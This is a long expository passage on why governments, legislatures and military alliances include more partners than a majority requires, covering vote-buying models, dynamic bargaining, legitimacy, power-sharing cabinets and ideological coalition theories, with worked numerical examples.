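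In their model, one buyer wants to pass a bill and makes offers to legislators first. A rival who wants to keep the existing law sees these offers before making its own. Suppose there are nine legislators, the bill needs five votes, and the rival is willing to spend 10. The legislators do not care about the bill and accept the higher offer, staying with the first buyer if the offers are equal.

If the first buyer has exactly five votes, the rival needs to win back only one. The rival can spend its whole budget of 10 on any of the five, so the first buyer must pay each of them 10, for a total of 50. With six votes, the rival must win back two. The first buyer can then pay each voter 5, for a total of 30, because any two would cost the rival 10. In general, a rival facing a coalition of k voters must win back k − 4 of them, so the first buyer must pay each voter 10/(k − 4).

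| Voters bought | Voters the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total cost | Total cost if each voter dislikes the bill by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 48.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 45.0 |

Buying all nine voters costs little more than a third as much as buying five. The payments have to be equal, or the rival will target the cheapest voters. With six voters, for example, payments of 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 and 4 total 30, the same as paying each voter 5, but the rival could win back two voters for 8 instead of 10. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, call equal protection a levelling strategy because it leaves no voter who is cheaper to win back than the others.

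The last column of the table covers the case where voters dislike the bill. Each must receive 3 to make up for supporting it, on top of the payment that protects against the rival. Adding a ninth voter now saves 0.5 on each of the other eight, or 4 in total, but the ninth costs 5, so a coalition of eight is cheapest.

The cheapest coalition gets smaller as voters dislike the bill more. Buying six voters costs less than buying five as long as each dislikes the bill by less than 20, which is twice the rival's budget. The minimal coalition of five is cheapest only above that point, which is why Groseclose and Snyder expected minimal winning coalitions to be rare when buyers compete in this order.

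The first buyer will pay only if the bill is worth the cost. If it were worth 15, the first buyer would offer nothing, because even the cheapest coalition of indifferent voters would cost 18. The rival would then win and would have no reason to pay for more than a bare majority, because nobody could bid after it. The model therefore predicts a large coalition only when the buyer must withstand another bid.

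When legislators disagree about the bill, the first buyer may not have to pay every supporter. Fehrler and Schneider give an example with seven legislators and four votes needed. Three value the bill's passage at 12.5 each, and four value its defeat at 19.5 each. If the rival will spend only 12, it cannot afford to turn any of the three supporters, so the first buyer can leave them unpaid and buy one opponent for 32. If the rival will spend 60, it can afford to turn supporters too. The cheapest safe coalition then has six members and costs 142, including 8 for each of the three supporters, who already wanted to vote for the bill. Groseclose and Snyder call a coalition flooded when the buyer pays every member and nonflooded when some members receive nothing.

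The political scientist Jeffrey Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, derived exact conditions under which the cheapest coalition is a bare majority or includes everyone. He also showed that Groseclose and Snyder's original article was wrong about a condition they had considered necessary for a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted his counterexample and explained that their proposition holds if the winning coalition is assumed to be nonflooded. They argued that another of Banks's results supported their broader claim that minimal coalitions should be rare. The correction does not affect the arithmetic for identical voters, which follows directly from what the rival would have to spend.

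A more serious objection concerns the order of the offers. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman asked in 2001 why one group should be able to act before the other, and what would stop both from approaching legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder answered that a new bill has to beat the existing law, so its supporters must build a coalition and its opponents can then respond. The opponents may get further chances if the coalition has to hold through several sessions.

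Fehrler and Schneider calculated how much the order of bidding matters in a legislature of three nearly indifferent voters. When the first buyer must bid openly before its rival, it buys all three voters for a total of 5. When the two bid simultaneously, the same buyer buys all three only a quarter of the time and two otherwise, spending 2.25 on average. It accepts a small risk of losing but still wins at least 96% of the time. Most of the surplus protects against a counteroffer, so a smaller coalition is usually enough when the rival cannot respond.

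They also ran the game with students as the buyers and a computer casting the legislators' votes. With seven legislators and open bidding, the students often bought more than a majority, and they bought fewer votes when legislators disliked the bill more, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that when legislators strongly dislike the bill, a richer rival leads the first buyer to form a larger coalition, but the average number of bribes fell instead. About a third of the first buyers offered nothing, although winning would still have been profitable. Many of the predicted patterns also appeared under simultaneous bidding, but less reliably.

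In Groseclose and Snyder's model, voters care about how they vote, whatever the outcome. A buyer therefore cannot lower their price by making each refusal less likely to change the outcome, as a buyer can in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model. Extra members help only by raising the amount a rival must spend to break the majority. Without a rival, a buyer facing nine indifferent voters could win with five at almost no cost.

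### Coalitions that outlast a single vote

Governments and budget agreements have to survive many rounds of bargaining. In *Dynamic Coalitions*, Baron and Bowen (2013) study a legislature that can redivide a dollar in every period. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the previous one stays in force unless a majority votes to replace it. They define a coalition as a group large enough to decide the vote, whose members all prefer keeping the present arrangement to starting again. A legislator can therefore receive money without belonging to the coalition.

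Suppose five legislators divide a dollar by majority vote, and three receive 24 cents each, a fourth receives 21 and the fifth receives 7. If this arrangement ends, a new one will assign the same shares at random, so each legislator can expect 20 cents on average. The first four therefore want to keep the arrangement, while the fifth wants to end it even though he also receives money. The coalition has four members, one more than it needs to win. If the fourth received 19 cents and the fifth 9, the fourth would also prefer to start again, and the coalition would have only three members.

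The three legislators with the largest shares could vote to divide the whole dollar among themselves and receive 33 cents each. But in the equilibria that Baron and Bowen study, any division outside the accepted pattern lasts for one period and then leads to a new coalition. Each of the three would gain about 9 cents once and lose an average of 4 cents in every later period. If they care enough about the future, they will leave the fourth member's share alone. McKelvey and Smith's proof of the size principle assumed that a smaller group could leave and keep its full value, which the group cannot expect to do here.

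Larger coalitions require more patience from legislators. Suppose each member receives 25 cents and each outsider nothing. By Baron and Bowen's condition, a three-member coalition can last if legislators value next period's gains at more than 88% of today's, and a four-member coalition can last if they value them at more than about 94%. A legislator who breaks up a four-member coalition has a better chance of being included in the next one, so the threat of starting again deters defection less.

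The threat disappears when all five receive 20 cents, because each can expect the same average after a collapse. In the simplest version of the model, where legislators are indifferent to risk and waste none of the dollar, a coalition of everyone with equal shares therefore cannot last. Someone must receive less than the average so that the others would expect to lose money in a collapse.

These results show that surplus coalitions can survive even when members have directly opposed interests, but they do not show that such coalitions will form. The same game has many equilibria with coalitions of different sizes. Baron and Bowen also assume that indifferent legislators vote to keep the existing division. If indifferent legislators vote for the new proposal instead, the game has an equilibrium in which the proposer has all the bargaining power for that period. Marco Battaglini and Thomas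 Palfrey's three-player experiments did not support that outcome and provided some evidence of lasting coalitions, although players did not always behave as an equilibrium requires.

### Needed to win and needed to last

It seems odd to call a partner surplus if the coalition would fall apart without it. The buyer who pays nine voters 2 each to keep them from a rival with a budget of 10 cannot spare any of them, even though the bill needs only five votes. If one voter leaves, the rival can win back four of the remaining eight for 8 and defeat the bill. Similarly, any five of the six legislators who trade votes on local projects can pass a bill, but five cannot keep the bargain going.

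Riker's appeal to leaders' beliefs made the size principle hard to refute. It would be just as hard to refute if we said that these coalitions obey it on the grounds that a bill has not won while a rival can still defeat it.

It is more useful to distinguish between needing a partner to win and needing one to last. Anyone can check whether a coalition needs a partner to win by looking at the weights and the rule in force. Its need for a partner to last depends on a particular threat, so anyone who explains the partner as insurance has to name that threat and show that it would succeed without the partner.

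A partner that provides insurance may still have little bargaining power. In Crombez's model, including both smaller parties reduces what each can demand, and in the nine-voter example each voter receives 2 instead of the 10 that a member of a minimal coalition would get. The leader needs the extra partners, but each can demand less because the others protect the leader against its defection.

A partner included only as insurance can lose its place if the leader finds an easier way to protect the coalition, so it has good reason to worry when the coalition becomes more secure. An agreement that courts can enforce would stop legislators from breaking a bargain after their own projects have passed, and a single vote on all the projects would give them no chance to. Similarly, a buyer who has paid nine legislators to guard against a rival's offers could drop four of them if the rival ran out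 of money.

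## Legitimacy and the power of outsiders to resist

Insurance protects a coalition from its own members and from rivals who bid for them. A coalition also has to deal with people who had no part in forming it and who may strike, rebel, evade taxes or obey only when watched. A leader includes a partner for legitimacy when the partner's presence makes these people believe they ought to respect the coalition's decisions.

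Suppose C and D govern the five-party parliament with 51 seats and invite E, which has 4 and is never pivotal. The constitution might require a minister from E's region, which would make E a necessary partner rather than a surplus one. Belgium's constitution, for example, requires equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, with a possible exception for the prime minister. Second chambers and supermajority rules can also make a partner necessary. Or E's supporters might run the ports, and C and D might fear a strike. E might also represent a minority that is too weak to harm the government, but whose exclusion would seem unfair to many other citizens and make them less willing to cooperate.

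Only the last of these is legitimacy in the strict sense. It is easy to confuse with fear because giving E a seat makes governing easier in both cases. But C and D could settle the port workers' grievance with higher wages and leave E in opposition. Citizens who object to E's exclusion would still object if the government paid E to stay out.

### Power-sharing and crisis cabinets

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known case for broad cabinets. In the late 1960s he asked why the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland were stable democracies even though religion, class or language divided their citizens into separate camps. He attributed their stability to what he called consociational democracy, in which the leaders of all the important camps govern together in a grand coalition. Each camp can also veto decisions that threaten its vital interests, receives a proportional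 share of public posts and money, and runs many of its own affairs.

Lijphart's argument covers a case that Riker's does not, in which the losers may refuse to accept the decision. Where voters rarely change camps, a camp that loses one election can expect to lose the next and has little reason to keep accepting majority rule. Leaders who want to hold the state together therefore cannot assume that the losers will consent.

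A grand coalition is not always a surplus coalition. Austria's People's Party and Socialists governed together until 1966, but from 1949 neither had a majority, so each needed the other. Before that, their coalition was surplus, because the People's Party had won 85 of 165 seats in 1945 and could have governed alone. It still shared power with the Socialists and, until 1947, with the Communists, who had four seats. Soviet troops were occupying part of the country, which may explain the Communists' post better than any wish to include every camp.

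Switzerland's four strongest parties have shared its seven-member government since 1959 under an arrangement known as the magic formula. In 1959, the three non-socialist parties together had a majority and could have excluded the Social Democrats, as they had for most of the country's history. But Swiss citizens can force a referendum on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures, so a large party outside the government can use referendums to defeat laws it could not stop in parliament. The Catholic Conservatives received their first seat in 1891, after they had helped to defeat a series of laws in this way. This looks like a concession to a group that could obstruct legislation. Such concessions can't fully explain the formula, however, because governing parties still campaign against the government's laws in referendums, so a seat secures only part of their cooperation.

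Leaders also widen their cabinets in emergencies. In May 1940 the British Conservatives had a majority in the House of Commons, but Winston Churchill brought Labour and the Liberals into his government. Ernest Bevin, who led the Transport and General Workers' Union, became Minister of Labour just as the state was taking powers to direct workers into war industries. Including all the main parties may have given the cabinet more legitimacy, so that voters accepted hardship more readily. The unions could also have disrupted production, a power that Labour's seats in parliament did not reflect. The coalition broke up about two weeks after Germany's surrender, before the war with Japan ended.

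### Military partners who add little force

Wars led by a dominant state offer clearer cases, because some of its partners can neither help much nor do harm. According to Kreps's *Coalitions of Convenience*, the United States acted with others in eight of ten military interventions after the Cold War, although it did not appear to need their help in Haiti, for example.

Henke (2019) studied why lead states recruit such partners and often pay them. A broad coalition makes it harder for foreign opponents to argue against the intervention. It can also calm critics at home who think the operation is too costly or too dangerous. Sometimes partners save the lead state money or lives. In Vietnam, it was cheaper for the United States to subsidise foreign soldiers than to send more of its own, so those soldiers were useful regardless of what people thought of their presence.

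The Korean War fits the legitimacy explanation better. Sixteen countries besides the United States sent ground troops. Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, doubted that they would give effective military help. Henke's archival evidence suggests that Acheson wanted to show the Soviet Union that American policy had broad international support, and hoped that a coalition would quiet isolationists at home. Few governments saw the war as their own, so Washington offered to pay for transport, equipment and supplies. Colombia, whose president was eager to fight communism but could not afford to, sent 1,068 ground troops and received $500,000 a month.

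These partners could bargain hard. In September 1951 South Africa threatened to withdraw unless the United States supplied it with new jets. It got them for $5,447 each, less than a tenth of the usual $58,000. Partners who serve as insurance often have to accept less because other members can replace them, but a partner recruited for show can demand more than its military contribution is worth because its departure is public. Weitsman, in *With a Little Help from Our Friends?*, makes this point about Moldova's 12 soldiers in Iraq. Their withdrawal would have made no military difference, but one more country would have abandoned the war.

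The coalition that the United States assembled for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 had 48 other members, some of which offered only political support. GAO's *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007), testimony from the auditing office of the United States Congress, traces their contributions:

| | December 2003 | May 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries other than the US with troops in Iraq | 33 | 25 |
| Their troops | 24,000 | 12,600 |

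By the later date the United States had 145,000 troops there, so its partners supplied about 8% of the force. The United States had also spent about $1.5 billion supporting troops from 20 countries. Britain was more than a token partner, with 46,000 troops in the operation at its peak in spring 2003.

Weitsman argues that the United States bought partners in Iraq to create an appearance of international support, but that this failed to give the war legitimacy. Many people at home and abroad continued to see the war as unilateral, and Kreps also describes Washington as having largely bypassed allies and institutions. Riegler, Lis and Hisarciklilar (2017), in *Buying Friends?*, cast some doubt on whether the partners were bought, since they found no evidence that countries dependent on American aid or investment were more likely to take part. However, they tested only for existing dependence,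 and a government that depended little on American money could still have joined in return for a new promise.

Survey experiments suggest why a long list of partners may fail to persuade. Wallace (2019), in *Supplying protection*, asked a representative sample of Americans about interventions to protect civilians and found that their support did not depend mainly on how much other countries contributed. *Social Cues*, which reports experiments in several countries, concludes that the endorsement of liberal democracies, acting through NATO, sways citizens and policymakers in other liberal democracies. It rejects the explanation that people want others to share the burden. If that is right, a partner's value depends on how much the audience respects its opinion. France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, and a few dozen smaller contingents could not make up for their absence. But both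 sets of experiments concern humanitarian interventions, and people may judge an invasion differently.

### When disruption earns a place

A group with no symbolic value may still earn a place in a coalition by threatening damage. *Cooperation and Retaliation in Legislative Bargaining* (Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras, 2021) analyzes when a leader should pay for such a group's cooperation. In its model, legislators divide a sum of money by majority vote. A randomly selected member proposes a division, and if it fails, another is selected at random. Some members, called active, can change the total. An active member may add to it if he supports the winning proposal, or reduce it if he does not, for instance through strikes or protests in his district.

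Suppose nine legislators divide 90, five votes are enough, and seven of the nine are "active" members, who can each destroy 5 if left out. A proposer has to pay each supporter what he could expect from waiting another round. That amount depends on patience, measured by the share of its value a payment keeps if it arrives one round later. If the share is 40%, an active member will settle for about 4.4. Including him saves 5, so the proposer includes all the active members, although the vote does not require it. If the share is 90%, each would want 11.25 as long as he could count on a place in the coalition. That is more than the damage he could do, so the proposer stops at a bare majority and accepts some destruction. In this example, the coalition includes every active member when the share is 45% or less, and falls to a bare majority when it is above about 53%.

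A member who cannot affect the total belongs to a surplus coalition here only if he is the proposer. Other proposers may want his vote to reach a bare majority, but once they have enough votes, they have no reason to give him anything. A member who can do damage is worth including beyond a majority only if the proposer would lose more from the damage than the member demands. For the votes of active members alone to produce a surplus, there must also be more of them than the proposer needs for a majority.

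Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras then let districts choose whether to become active. If districts give up nothing by becoming active, all those that can will do so, because active members expect to receive more than passive ones. A government that gives ministries to groups because they can riot therefore gives other groups a reason to develop the same ability. This is another difference from legitimacy. If a group is included because the public thinks it deserves a voice, rioting does not strengthen its claim and may well weaken it.

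The model assumes that excluded members carry out their threats. Retaliating usually leaves a group worse off, and once the money has gone elsewhere, a disappointed group may prefer to stay quiet. Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras justify the assumption by reputation, because if a group fails to retaliate once, nobody will believe its next threat. Without this concern for reputation, a proposer could buy off some excluded members with very little.

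### Ethnic groups in African cabinets

The threat of disruption is most serious where a government can fall to a coup or a rebellion. In *How Is Power Shared In Africa?* (a 2012 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2015), Francois, Rainer and Trebbi examined cabinets in fifteen African countries, most of them autocracies, from independence to 2004. They listed each year's ministers from yearbooks and identified the ethnicity of more than 90% of them through biographical databases, online searches and local experts. They compared each ethnic group's share of posts with its share of the population.

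The cabinets often represented groups making up more than 80% of the population, making them much broader than the usual picture of one ethnic group monopolising the state. Groups with at least 10% of the population held at least one post in 94.5% of the yearly observations, and groups with at least 5% did so in 83.7%. No leader's own group exceeded 30% of the population, so leaders needed partners even to represent a bare majority, but most cabinets represented well over a majority.

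A single minister could be a token, so the shares of posts are more informative. A group's share of the cabinet rose by about 0.77 percentage points for each additional point of its share of the population. The leader's group received a bonus of about 11 points, or 1.75 posts on top of the leader's own in an average cabinet of 25. The link with population was almost as strong for the most powerful posts, such as defence and finance. Ordinary members of each group did not necessarily gain much, because, as Francois and colleagues point out, the ministries went to a small elite who may have kept the benefits.

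They argue that leaders face two threats. Outsiders may start a revolution, which is more likely to succeed the more people the government leaves out, so this threat determines how many people the coalition must represent. Insiders may stage a coup, so the leader has to share out the posts in a way that gives each included group enough to keep it loyal.

Suppose, for illustration, that exclusion is worth 4 to a group's elite and a fresh start under a new leader is worth 10. In the model, all the outsiders join a revolution once it begins, and its chance of success equals their share of the population. If fighting destroys a tenth of the value of holding power, outsiders gain from revolution once they exceed about 7% of the population. If it destroys three tenths, they must exceed about 29%. Leaders should therefore form the broadest cabinets where rebellion destroys the least value.

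A leader in this model never includes more people than the threat requires, and may even recruit only part of an ethnic group. This follows Riker's reasoning but uses a different quota. The coalition is as small as the leader can safely make it, though it looks oversized by the standard of a parliamentary majority, which Francois and colleagues doubt is relevant to an autocracy.

The evidence that cabinets were proportional is stronger than the evidence that fear made them so. Francois and colleagues use the cabinets themselves to estimate how destructive a revolution would be, so a broad cabinet automatically implies a serious threat. For Guinea, whose cabinets represented about 92% of the population, they conclude that a revolution would destroy only 1% of the value of government, which is hard to believe. Their model did fit the data better than the alternatives they tested, which left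 out these threats. Leonardo Arriola's 2009 work, which they cite, adds a different kind of support by linking the expansion of African cabinets to leaders' survival in office. He wrote that all African leaders had used cabinet appointments "as an instrument for managing elite relations". Still, a leader who believed in national unity could have distributed posts in much the same way.

### Partners who can neither help nor harm

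To tell these motives apart, we can ask whether a leader would still invite the partner if no audience cared and the partner could do no harm. Acheson almost certainly would not have invited Colombia. Its troops cost money, he expected little from his partners militarily, and he wanted them there to impress Moscow and the American public. The African leaders in Francois and colleagues' model would drop any group that lost the ability to rebel. Churchill's case is less clear, because Labour also had able ministers and shared his aim of defeating Germany.

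A sceptic will say that actors who include partners for legitimacy therefore do need them. If Acheson could not have kept up the war without public support, and could not have kept that support without partners, then he needed partners just as he needed soldiers. On this view the coalition was no larger than it had to be, and would have seemed too large only to an observer who counted troops alone.

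The sceptic's argument is often right, but it has to be shown case by case. The sceptic should be able to say who would have withdrawn their cooperation and how that would have hurt the coalition. This is easy for Switzerland, where a party outside the government could force a referendum, but much harder for Iraq. If Weitsman is right that the small contingents won over almost nobody, then the United States did not need them for legitimacy, whatever its leaders believed. The argument also does not get rid of the norm, because a leader who recruits partners purely out of calculation will succeed only if somebody in the audience sincerely thinks their presence matters.

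Some scholars think leaders follow such norms themselves. A review for ISSF, a forum on international security, says some scholars explain military coalitions by burden-sharing and others by a sense of what is appropriate. Weitsman's evidence fits the second explanation. Partners in Iraq and Kosovo slowed decisions, complicated command and required costly support. Yet she thinks fighting in coalitions had become such a strong habit that even the Bush administration felt unable to invade Iraq without one.

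A leader who gives up a lot to include a partner may be following a norm, or may wrongly expect the partner to be useful. Officials may have wrongly believed, for example, that the Iraq coalition would win support. Some people in government may also have a material motive for wanting partners. The ISSF review reports Stefano Recchia's argument that American generals favour multilateral humanitarian missions because partners relieve the military of burdens it does not want. Better evidence of a norm would be a leader who invited a partner knowing that it would be more of a burden than a help. Kreps gives some reason to doubt that such leaders are common in war, because she finds that states accept the delays of coalition-building when threats are distant but tend to go ahead without partners when they think they have little time.

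## Shared aims and ideological position

A leader who cares only about ministries gives something up with every extra partner. If the leader also cares about policy, adding a partner with similar aims may mean giving up very little, and the leader may gain if that partner moves policy in the direction the leader prefers.

*Coalition Formation and Social Choice* (van Deemen, 1991) describes how Riker later placed all cooperation on a scale between two ideals. At one end is a team whose members all want the same result equally strongly. At the other, the winners use the whole group's authority mainly for their own benefit, and the losers have to go along. Most coalitions fall somewhere between, but Riker thought politics lay closer to the second end, where the size principle applies. A team at the first end has no reason to leave anyone out, because nobody's benefit shrinks when the team grows.

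### The party in the middle

In *Conflict of Interest* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that parties try to form coalitions whose members disagree as little as possible. He ordered parties from left to right and called a coalition connected if it skips no party between its leftmost and rightmost members. He predicted that only minimal connected winning coalitions would form. These are connected majority coalitions that would either lose their majority or have a gap if any member left.

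Suppose four parties, W, X, Y and Z, stand in that order from left to right and have 30, 8, 25 and 37 of 100 seats. W and Y together have a majority of 55 seats, but they are not connected because X lies between them. Under Axelrod's theory, their coalition would therefore include X as a surplus partner, bringing it to 63 seats.

The only other minimal connected winning coalition is Y+Z, with 62 seats. X+Y+Z is also connected, but X is at its edge and could leave without opening a gap. Axelrod's theory therefore allows surplus partners in the middle of a coalition but never at either end. Y is in a stronger position than X, since neither the parties to its left nor the party to its right can win without it. Van Deemen proves that every connected winning coalition must include a party in that position.

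Axelrod reasoned that parties disagree less when their positions are less spread out. Their order from left to right is enough to make some comparisons, even if the distances between them are unknown. For instance, W+X+Y must be less spread out than W+X+Z, because Y is closer to the other two than Z is. The Dutch social scientist Abram de Swaan objected that this does not show why a connected coalition should have less conflict than the same coalition without its middle party. W+X+Y covers the same range as W+Y. If neighbouring parties are one unit apart, adding X lowers the average distance between two members from 2 to 1.33, but three pairs of parties then have to agree instead of one.

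Including X requires little extra compromise on policy, because its position lies between those of W and Y, who have to compromise somewhere in that range anyway. But X will still want ministries, about one in eight if the parties divide them in proportion to their seats, and W and Y need some reason to give these up.

### Holding the balance inside a coalition

De Swaan's own theory, published in 1973, gives a reason for Y. He assumed that each party wants to be in a winning coalition whose policy is as close as possible to its position. To predict that policy, the parties look for the member with at least as many seats as the difference between the seats to its left and the seats to its right, so that neither side can outvote the other without it. De Swaan called this member pivotal, but "balancing member" avoids confusion with a party that decides whether the coalition wins. The parties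 expect the coalition's policy to be near the balancing member's position, shifted towards whichever side has more seats.

In W+Y, W holds the balance because its 30 seats exceed Y's 25. When X joins, W's 30 seats are to X's left and Y's 25 are to its right. X's 8 seats exceed the difference of 5, so X now holds the balance.

| Coalition | Seats | Balancing member | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
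| W+Y | 55 | W | near W, shifted right |
| W+X+Y | 63 | X | near X, shifted left |
| W+X+Y+Z | 100 | Y | near Y, shifted left |
| Y+Z | 62 | Z | near Z, shifted left |

X can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, but in government with W and Y it can settle their disagreements. Y benefits because policy moves towards its own position, and it may think this worth giving up a few ministries. W gives up ministries too, but policy moves away from its position, so it would rather govern with Y alone.

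The Christian Democrats were in W's position after the Dutch election of September 1989. From left to right, the main parties were Green Left with 6 seats, Labour with 49, the left-liberal D66 with 12, the Christian Democrats with 54 and the conservative liberals with 22. A majority required 76 seats. Labour and the Christian Democrats formed a government without D66, which stood between them, so the coalition was not connected. Van Deemen points out that D66 would have held the balance of power within the coalition if it had joined, which gave the Christian Democrats a reason to keep it out.

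D66 could have helped the Christian Democrats balance a government with the conservative liberals. The two parties had exactly 76 seats together, but the liberals would have pulled the Christian Democrats to the right. Adding D66 on the left would have reduced the difference in seats between the Christian Democrats' partners on either side from 22 to 10. Van Deemen's theory of balanced coalitions assumes that a centre party wants this difference to be as small as possible. It predicted a four-party government that also included Green Left, with a difference of only 4. The Christian Democrats instead chose Labour, which gave them the largest difference of any coalition in which they held the balance. This choice is consistent with wanting to keep D66 from holding the balance, but not with wanting balance in general.

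De Swaan predicted that a winning coalition can form unless all the members of some other winning coalition would prefer that other one. For W, X, Y and Z, this rules out only three of the eight winning coalitions. W+Y, W+X+Y and the coalition of all four survive, so the theory permits surplus partners but does not predict when they will be included. The theory can also contradict itself. If three parties have one vote each and the two outer parties form a coalition, both hold the balance, and the theory places the coalition's policy on both sides of the middle party. Requiring the balancing member to have more seats than the difference between the coalition's seats to its left and to its right removes the contradiction, but then neither party holds the balance and the theory cannot locate the policy.

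De Swaan also tried a version in which parties prefer connected coalitions to all others. Van Deemen finds contradictions in this version too, because a party may have to prefer a connected coalition even when another coalition offers a policy closer to its own. When De Swaan compared both versions with cabinets in nine European countries, the first failed. He judged the results for the second "not entirely sufficient to accept, but too good to reject".

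### When everyone wants to escape the existing policy

Parties with very different aims may also govern together because they all dislike the policy already in force. *Elections, Governments, and Parliaments in Proportional Representation Systems* (Baron and Diermeier, 2001) showed how this can make a broad coalition attractive. *Policy Dynamics and Inefficiency in a Parliamentary Democracy with Proportional Representation* (Baron, Diermeier and Fong, 2007) restates the model with three parties whose preferred policies form a triangle with sides of length 1. A party's loss from a policy is the square of the distance between that policy and the one the party prefers.

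Suppose no party has a majority and any two can govern. One party proposes a policy and a transfer of office benefits, such as jobs for party supporters or seats on the boards of public companies. If any invited party refuses, the existing policy stays in force. The proposer can therefore demand office benefits from each partner in return for whatever improvement the new policy brings that partner.

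A government of two parties does best with a policy halfway between them, where each loses 1/4. A government of all three does best at the centre of the triangle, where each loses 1/3. Moving to the centre raises the loss of the first two parties by 1/12 each, or 1/6 together. The third party will compensate them by up to the difference between its loss under the existing policy and 1/3, so including it is worthwhile if it loses at least 1/2 under the existing policy.

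| Loss to each other party under the existing policy | Proposer's payoff with one partner | Proposer's payoff with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The payoffs in the table are the office benefits the proposer collects minus its own loss from the new policy. When the existing policy gives each of the other parties a loss of 2, a single partner will give up 1.75 in office benefits to change it, while two partners will give up 1.67 each. The proposer includes the surplus partner because that partner gives up benefits to join, like the fourth player in Butterworth's example. This requires parties to have enough office benefits to give up, which the model assumes.

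Once the government has moved policy to the centre, the proposer no longer has a reason to include every party. Each party then loses only 1/3 under the existing policy, so the next proposer does better with one partner. Baron and Diermeier conclude that if parties and voters do not look ahead and shocks can change the existing policy, all-party governments form only in a crisis.

Parties that do look ahead may create the crisis themselves. Baron and colleagues consider two governing parties that expect to bargain again after the next election. If voters always support the nearest party and the parties care enough about the future, the two choose a policy so far from the third party's position that the next government will include all three. Whoever forms that government can then extract benefits from both partners. However, there is little evidence that real governments follow the basic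 pattern, since Volden and Carrubba did not find that more extreme existing policies led to oversized cabinets.

### Benefits that reach everyone

A coalition gives up almost nothing by including a surplus partner when it cannot keep a policy's benefits from reaching that partner. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman 2007) models a legislature that divides a dollar between a shared good, which benefits every member, and private projects that each benefit only one. As in Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras's model, randomly chosen members make proposals until a majority accepts one, and each delay reduces the value of the dollar.

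A member's payoff is αx + qy, where x is the money spent on that member's own project and y is the money spent on the shared good. A dollar spent on the project is worth α to the member, and a dollar spent on the shared good is worth q. Suppose there are nine members, q is 1 and each delay reduces payoffs by 20%.

| Value of private spending (α) | Spent on the shared good | Kept by the proposer | Paid to others | Votes in favour |
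|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 cents | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 40 cents | 60 cents | 0 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 53 cents | 47 cents | 0 | 9 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 64 cents | 9 cents each to four members | 5 |

In the second row, each of the other eight members gets 40 cents' worth of benefit by voting yes. A member who votes no can expect the next proposer to divide the dollar the same way. The member would then get 40 cents' worth from the shared good again, plus a one-in-nine chance of being the proposer and keeping 60 cents, which is worth another 10 cents on average. The delay reduces the total from 50 cents to 40, so the member gains nothing by voting no.

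The proposer needs only four of these eight votes, but the spending that satisfies four members satisfies all eight. When private projects are worth more than about 2.8 times as much as the shared good, paying four members individually becomes cheaper, and the coalition shrinks to a bare majority. Volden and Wiseman expect oversized coalitions when members value the shared good highly, when members lose a lot from delay, and when the legislature is large, since buying votes one at a time then costs more.

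Private projects are less valuable in the second row than in the third, so members care relatively more about the shared good. Yet the proposer spends only 40 cents on it, down from 53. Members who badly want the shared good are reluctant to vote down a proposal that provides some of it, and the proposer uses their reluctance to keep more money. Spending the whole dollar on the shared good would bring the nine members a total benefit of 9, while spending it on private projects would bring only 1.5.

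When members differ in what they want, those who already like a policy may get nothing extra for supporting it. Volden and Wiseman cite President Clinton's effort to pass the North American Free Trade Agreement as an example. Republicans who supported free trade formed the core of his coalition, and he promised favours to the other members whose votes he needed.

### Why give a friend a ministry?

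X would probably vote for much of W and Y's programme from outside the government, so W and Y could have its support and keep all the ministries. Minority governments regularly rely on parties outside the cabinet, and *Under the Influence* (Anghel and Thürk, 2019) describes the concessions these governments make in return. *It's time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability* (Krauss and Thürk) argues that some of them are as stable and effective as majority governments. If a party whose votes are needed can accept staying outside, policy agreement alone does not explain why a party whose votes are not needed should get a ministry.

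Friendly parties do not always stay outside, though. In the model in *A Theory of Minority and Majority Governments* (Kalandrakis 2015), only majority governments form when parties have no significant disagreements, while minority governments can form when parties are far apart. This result concerns partners needed for a majority, so it still does not explain why X is included. Y may want X in the cabinet because ministers often settle policy before parliament votes, and X can help Y against W at that stage only if it is a member. W and Y may also doubt that X's support will last, but in that case they are including it as insurance.

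If Y wants X for X's ideological position, any other party with 8 seats and the same position would do as well. X would lose its value to Y if X moved to the left of W. If Y wants X's policies, it can adopt them and leave X out of the coalition. Y does not need to care in either case whether X or its supporters do well. Two parties may both want cleaner rivers, for example, without either caring about the other's voters.

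A leader who cared about a partner would give it things that the leader did not want for itself, even when the partner's votes and position made no difference. Volden and Wiseman's payoff, αx + qy, excludes this motive because it does not include what other members receive for their own projects. Suppose a leader divides a dollar with a partner it does not need, and values the partner's benefit a tenth as much as its own. If every cent is worth the same, the leader keeps the whole dollar, as it would unless it valued the partner's benefit at least as much as its own. If each extra cent is worth less than the one before, even this weak concern can lead the leader to share. For instance, if the value of money is proportional to the logarithm of the amount, the leader gives the partner about 9 cents.

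## How common surplus coalitions are and which explanations fit the records

Any of these motives can produce a surplus coalition, so knowing that a coalition has surplus members reveals little about why it formed. Large sets of cases are more useful because they show how often parties include partners they do not need, and whether they do so under the conditions a particular explanation requires.

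### Surplus cabinets in Western Europe

*Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta, 2023) sorts 698 cabinets from 20 countries between 1945 and 2021 into five types.

| Type of cabinet | Share of all cabinets |
|---|---|
| Surplus majority coalition | 31.0% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
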